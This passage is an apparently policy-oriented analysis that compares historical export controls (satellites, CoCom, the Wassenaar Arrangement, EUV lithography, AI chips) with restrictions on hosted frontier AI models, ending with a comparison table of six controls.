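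The largest difference from supercomputers is that a hosted model stays with its supplier. The United States needed two years to get 16 computers moved across a Russian town, while Anthropic switched off its models worldwide in five hours. A supplier can also see what customers ask a model to do, without waiting for a foreign government to let inspectors in. A mistaken approval therefore does less harm, so officials can risk approving customers sooner than they could for a supercomputer.

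Keeping the model rather than releasing it also prevents the simple copying that made encryption so hard to contain. An encryption program could be copied perfectly onto a single disk. Distillation can still produce an imperfect copy of a model, but it takes millions of exchanges with it.

Two versions of a hosted model, such as Fable and Mythos, are also easier to maintain than two versions of a boxed program, because only the safeguards differ. But nearly everyone, including most Americans, gets the more restricted version, as happened with Netscape's 40-bit browser. Filters meant to keep attack code from other people therefore also block some harmless requests from American programmers.

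The Bernstein case concerned the right to publish, so it would help a developer that wants to publish weights more than a customer who has lost hosted access. However, a court might be less willing to treat weights as speech than it would source code, because programmers read source code to learn how a program works, and nobody can read billions of numbers that way.

Control over the servers does not stop a foreign rival from selling a substitute, which is how Brokat won the German banks. It may even help the rival, because a bank that relies on a hosted model can lose access overnight, whereas a bank that bought a 40-bit browser in 1996 could keep using it whatever Washington did next. The rival may also win all of a customer's business, as Brokat did, since a customer that leaves because it can't get help with security testing will probably move its ordinary programming work too.

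Officials can check the industry's claims more easily than they could in 2002, when Commerce relied on predictions about Itanium servers that mostly did not exist yet. If a developer says that an open-weight model already matches the one it wants to release, CAISI can download the open-weight model and run the same tests on both.

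## Satellites and Cold War allied controls: the price of acting alone and the limits of acting together

Competition from foreign suppliers was a major reason the encryption limits ended in 2000. American satellite manufacturers faced foreign competition too, but the rules restricting their exports lasted from 1999 to 2014. Under those rules, the United States treated every commercial satellite as a weapon, which no other space-faring country did. During the Cold War, by contrast, it had controlled exports jointly with its allies through a committee called CoCom, which lasted 45 years.

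### The launch failures in China

Chinese rockets failed while carrying American-built satellites in 1992, 1995 and 1996. The manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, helped investigate the failures. Their help worried security officials because a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit has much in common with a long-range missile.

In 1996, a Long March 3B rocket failed and destroyed Intelsat 708, a Loral satellite. Loral helped China investigate the failure, and a team from several US agencies later studied that help. The House Select Committee's *Satellite Launches in the PRC*, part of what became known as the Cox Report, gives the team's conclusions. The team thought that Loral's help might have let China find the cause sooner and could make Chinese rockets more reliable. Its greatest technical concern was that Chinese engineers had seen how Western companies diagnose a failure, which could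 improve every Chinese missile and rocket.

These are mostly statements about what could have happened. The Congressional Research Service's *China* records that China then reported 28 successful launches in a row, but Chinese engineers had their own reasons to fix their rockets. The legal case was simpler because the companies had shared technical information without State Department licences. Loral settled for $20 million in 2002. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million in 2003.

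The Commerce Department had taken over the licensing of commercial satellites earlier in the 1990s, but according to The Space Review, it was unclear whether Commerce had the authority to approve such help. Congress settled the question with a 1998 law that returned all satellites and their parts to the State Department's munitions list from 15 March 1999. The law tightened the rules on satellite sales to every country, although the companies' violation had been giving advice about rockets to one.

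### The price of one American part

The State Department's rules for weapons, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), still apply to an American part after it is built into a foreign product. If a French company puts a $5,000 American valve in a $200 million satellite for a customer in Brazil, it needs an American licence under ITAR to deliver the satellite. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a foreign product can normally be sold without a licence if controlled American parts make up less than a quarter of its value. ITAR therefore gives the French company good reason to buy a Belgian valve, even a slightly worse one.

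The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), a report to Congress, found that uncertainty about licences had encouraged other countries to develop "ITAR-free" satellites, which used no American suppliers. Thales Alenia Space, a French-Italian manufacturer, sold a line of them. Congress had passed the law to stop American companies from helping China's rocket industry. According to Connectivity Business' *US government report recommends satellite export changes*, all foreign commercial satellites contained American parts at the time, so Washington could keep them all off Chinese rockets. Operators that bought ITAR-free satellites could use Chinese rockets again, sometimes for less money.

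The rules also took up a lot of officials' time. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licence applications for satellite parts going to 36 close partner countries. It approved 95.7 per cent without conditions, and only about six were refused or returned for lack of information. Companies may not apply for sales they expect officials to block, so a low refusal rate doesn't prove that a control is useless. But these sales were all to friendly countries, and many would have needed no licence under Commerce's rules.

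The law did not cover some of the riskier work. It required government monitors at launches in most countries outside NATO, at the manufacturer's expense. In Russia, the manufacturer had to guard the table built for its satellite even after the satellite had been moved to the rocket. But the law did not require monitoring when American and Russian engineers discussed how to modify a Russian engine for a new American rocket.

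### How much of the loss the rules caused

The Space Review puts the average American share of commercial satellite manufacturing at 83 per cent before the 1999 change and 50 per cent some years after it. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) cites an Air Force study in which the share fell from 63 per cent in 1998 to 41 per cent in 2005. The two counts start far apart, presumably because they cover different years or kinds of sale, but both show the United States losing more than a third of its share.

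The telecoms crash of 2000 and 2001 came soon after the new rules and reduced satellite orders, so American sales would have fallen anyway. The crash would have lowered the American share of sales only if American manufacturers lost a larger fraction of their orders than European ones did, which probably happened to some extent. American companies had built much of the 1990s wave of satellite phone networks, such as Iridium, which went bankrupt in 1999. A count that includes those dozens of satellites would show the American share falling once the building stopped, whatever the export rules.

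European governments had also wanted a satellite industry of their own for decades, and they paid for much of its research through the European Space Agency. The market is small too, so a few contracts can change market shares noticeably. If operators order 25 large satellites in a year, three contracts account for 12 percentage points.

The best evidence against the rules is what buyers did. After 1999, Chinese operators chose no satellites subject to American export rules and bought European ones instead. A slump or a subsidy would not have produced such a clean break or led Thales to replace American parts that worked well. American firms almost certainly lost their Chinese customers and part of their components business because of the rules. The rules probably also caused some of the remaining loss, but nobody seems to have convincingly separated their effect from that of other causes.

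### Why the satellite control lasted 15 years

This control survived the commercial pressure that had built up by about 2003, mainly because Congress had put it in a statute and taken away the president's power to change it. Satellites and their parts were the only civilian goods that the law required officials to treat as weapons. Manufacturers that wanted relief had to win majorities in both houses, and legislators who voted for it risked being accused of helping China improve its missiles. By contrast, Nvidia needed only the president's agreement to get the H20 ban reversed, which took three months.

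The Defense and State Departments told Congress in May 2011 that it could safely return ordinary communications satellites to Commerce Department control on certain conditions, according to Satellite Today's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011). Some lawmakers were still wary of the administration's plan to rewrite the whole munitions list, and Space Foundation's *Congressional Hearing Report* (2012) records a warning at a House hearing that the plan's "many complexities" demanded close scrutiny. President Obama signed the repeal on 2 January 2013, according to the Office of Space Commerce, and the State Department published its revised satellite category in the Federal Register on 13 May 2014.

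After fifteen years of commercial pressure, the reform made sales to allies easier but did not reopen the market in China, the country that had prompted the law. The two departments had recommended refusing nearly all satellite exports to China, including any European satellite with even one specially designed American connector.

*Decoupling in Strategic Technologies*, a study by Georgetown University's CSET, is more favourable to satellite controls in general. It finds that they slowed rivals for a time because only a few countries made the most advanced parts, but lost much of their effect as the technology became commonplace. That is a reasonable defence of controls on the most advanced parts, but it is harder to extend to valves and connectors.

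### How CoCom worked

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, met in Paris from 1949 to 1994. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. Spain and Australia joined in the 1980s, bringing the total to 17. CoCom had no treaty because some governments did not want to advertise that they were discriminating against the Soviet bloc.

Members agreed on lists of goods that none of them would freely sell to communist countries. A government whose company wanted to sell a listed item could ask for an exception, for example because the item no longer had much military value. As the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* explains, approval had to be unanimous, so any member could veto another's sale. Each government then licensed and policed its own companies.

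Members also bargained over the lists. *Trade as a strategic weapon* (Mastanduno, 1988) describes how they cut the lists from 474 items to 252 in 1954. In return, the United States got the others to enforce the remaining controls more strictly. That was probably a good deal for Washington, since a government has little reason to chase smugglers of goods it thinks should be legal.

### When the allies complied

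In CoCom's first years Western Europe depended on American aid. In 1951 Congress passed the Battle Act, which threatened to cut off aid to countries selling strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. But the act let the president make exceptions, and he did, because the State Department thought coercion would damage the alliance. The Korean War persuaded European governments to accept a much broader embargo, and according to Mastanduno, fear influenced them more than American threats did. As the fear faded, they pressed for the 1954 cuts to the embargo.

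Lind and Mastanduno judge that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had agreed on a narrow embargo. They gave up little trade, since the Soviet bloc accounted for at most 10 per cent of their total.

Discipline weakened in the 1970s as relations with Moscow improved. Members asked for thousands of exceptions a year, and the United States was one of the worst offenders. The Nixon administration let the American company Bryant Grinder sell the Soviets precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably helped them improve their missile guidance. As Washington requested more exceptions, other members did too. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the allies agreed to stop granting exceptions to the Soviet Union for goods under the general embargo, according to the National Academies.

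When Poland declared martial law in 1981, the Reagan administration imposed sanctions on the Soviet Union and applied them to European companies supplying a gas pipeline from Siberia. European governments told the companies to fulfil their contracts, and Washington dropped the sanctions in November 1982. The allies' agreement to keep military technology from the Soviets did not extend to letting the United States use export controls to punish Moscow for its behaviour in Poland.

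CoCom's effect is hard to measure. The Pentagon calculated that Soviet spying and smuggling had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. That was still a long lead, but Lind and Mastanduno attribute much of the Soviet lag to central planning, because factory managers had quotas to meet and little reason to adopt new methods. Chinese companies are much better than Soviet factories were at using the technology they obtain.

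### Toshiba and Kongsberg

Toshiba Machine, a Japanese manufacturer, had turned down Soviet requests for its advanced milling machines. It reconsidered when it learned that French firms were selling the Soviets similar machines in breach of CoCom's rules. France's excuse was that its machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that CoCom "did not work very well". In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, sold the Soviets computer-controlled machines that a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. American intelligence analysts discovered the propellers in 1987.

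The machines were probably only part of the reason the submarines became harder to find. An American spy ring led by John Walker had told the Soviet navy how easily the United States could track them.

Toshiba's chairman and president lost their jobs over the scandal, and Japan raised its penalties for illegal exports. In 1988 Congress barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm from the American market for three years and stopped the US government from buying most of the parent company's products for the same period. These sanctions may have deterred other companies, but they did not reverse the reduction in the submarines' noise.

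Toshiba Machine behaved much like an AI developer that will wait for approval until it learns that a rival has released early. Prompt action against the French firms might have kept Toshiba Machine from breaking the rules, but CoCom could not punish anyone.

### What replaced CoCom

CoCom's members disbanded it in 1994, after the Soviet bloc had collapsed. In 1996 a larger group of countries set up the Wassenaar Arrangement, which now has 42 participants, including Russia. They keep a common control list and exchange information, but each government decides for itself what to sell and to whom. *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls* (2023), a paper from CISSM at the University of Maryland, distinguishes controls that unite allies against adversaries from controls that unite suppliers against worrying buyers. CoCom was the first kind. Wassenaar is closer to the second,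 though its members have not agreed on which buyers are worrying.

The main loss when Wassenaar replaced CoCom was the veto, so a member can now object to another member's sale but can't stop it. The members also no longer share an adversary, and Russia has used its seat to obstruct updates to the control list.

The United States now negotiates controls on China with one government at a time. This leaves gaps, because Washington usually announces a restriction before its partners do. Chinese companies used one of these gaps to stockpile chipmaking machines that American rules already restricted but Dutch and Japanese rules did not yet.

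An arrangement like CoCom would suit frontier models less well than it suited machine tools. CoCom needed Japan and Norway because they made goods that the Soviets could buy instead of American ones. The best foreign substitutes for American models are Chinese, so allies matter mostly as customers. Washington would need them to accept waiting for access more than it would need them to block their own exports.

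### One supplier of lithography machines

Lithography machines print circuits onto silicon, and the most advanced use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. China has been unable to buy them since 2019, according to *High Technology Competition*.

The control has been unusually easy to run. An EUV machine is about the size of a bus and needs ASML's engineers to install and maintain it, so the company knows where its machines are. No other supplier can take the sale, and officials need the cooperation of only a few governments. American pressure still mattered. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch agreed to limit chip technology exports only "under significant duress".

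In June 2026 Lutnick told ASML's executives that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. ASML denied it (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). ASML has an obvious interest in denying it, but it is also the company best placed to know. A cabinet secretary's involvement over a single machine suggests how tight the control has been, compared with the control on AI chips, which smugglers have moved by the thousand.

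Even so, the control has not stopped China from getting advanced chips. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC has used older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines to make chips that would normally require EUV, though more of them are faulty. Congress therefore wants to go further with the MATCH Act, which would ban sales to China of immersion DUV machines, the best of the older type. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), a pseudonymous blog, reported in November that the bill was attached to the Senate's defence bill, in a version that would also stop ASML from servicing machines already in China. The blog estimates that about 350 are in operation. Ending service is the nearest physical equivalent to cutting off hosted access, but a machine without spare parts can run for months before it fails.

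The wider control would cost much more. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), it would put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales this year, and its finance chief says the law would speed up Chinese development of competing machines (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has a commercial interest in saying this, but the claim is plausible because Chinese companies are already working on their own machines and a ban would guarantee them customers.

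The Dutch government has turned against this extension. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), a Chinese state media article that relays Reuters and Bloomberg, reports that Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that he was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill from passing. If it passes, he will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU. The Netherlands has tolerated a ban on its most advanced machines for seven years, but it objects to Washington's attempt to ban older ones through American law.

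### Six controls compared

| Control | Suppliers | Ease of copying | Allied support | Pace of improvement | Years held | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Many, in 35 countries besides the US | Very easy | Partial | Fast | 8 (1992–2000, for the 40-bit and 56-bit limits) | Officials dropped most limits |
| Supercomputers | Two main countries | Hard, but clusters were a partial substitute | Strong | Very fast | 18 (1984–2002) | Officials raised the threshold until it covered few machines |
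| Satellites | A few American and European firms | Hard | None | Slow | 15 (1999–2014) | Congress repealed it but kept the bar on China |
| CoCom's lists | Mainly the member countries | Varied | Strong but uneven | Varied | 45 (1949–1994) | The Soviet bloc collapsed |
| EUV lithography | One firm | Very hard | Dutch government, under pressure | Slow | 7 so far | Still in force |
| AI chips | Nvidia and a few others | Hard to copy, easy to smuggle | Partial | Fast | 4 so far | Still in force, after several reversals |

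Six cases are enough to disprove a claim that allows no exceptions. The satellite rules lasted 15 years while American firms lost market share, so commercial losses do not always end a control quickly. The rules also lasted without allied support, although the lack of it helped European firms take the business.

The cases can't show which condition matters most, because the conditions tend to occur together. Encryption had many suppliers and was easy to copy, while EUV machines have one supplier and are very hard to copy. Either difference could explain why the encryption controls gave way and the EUV controls have held. The cases also overlap, since CoCom's lists included computers.

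How long a control lasts is also a poor measure of its success. The satellite rules lasted nearly twice as long as the encryption limits but probably did less for security, at least where they applied to ordinary parts for allies. The record also probably makes controls look less stable than they are, because a control that caused a scandal or a trade dispute gets a congressional report, while one that companies quietly obeyed may leave little trace.

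None of the six covered a service that the supplier can switch off within hours, and none was meant to last only a few weeks.
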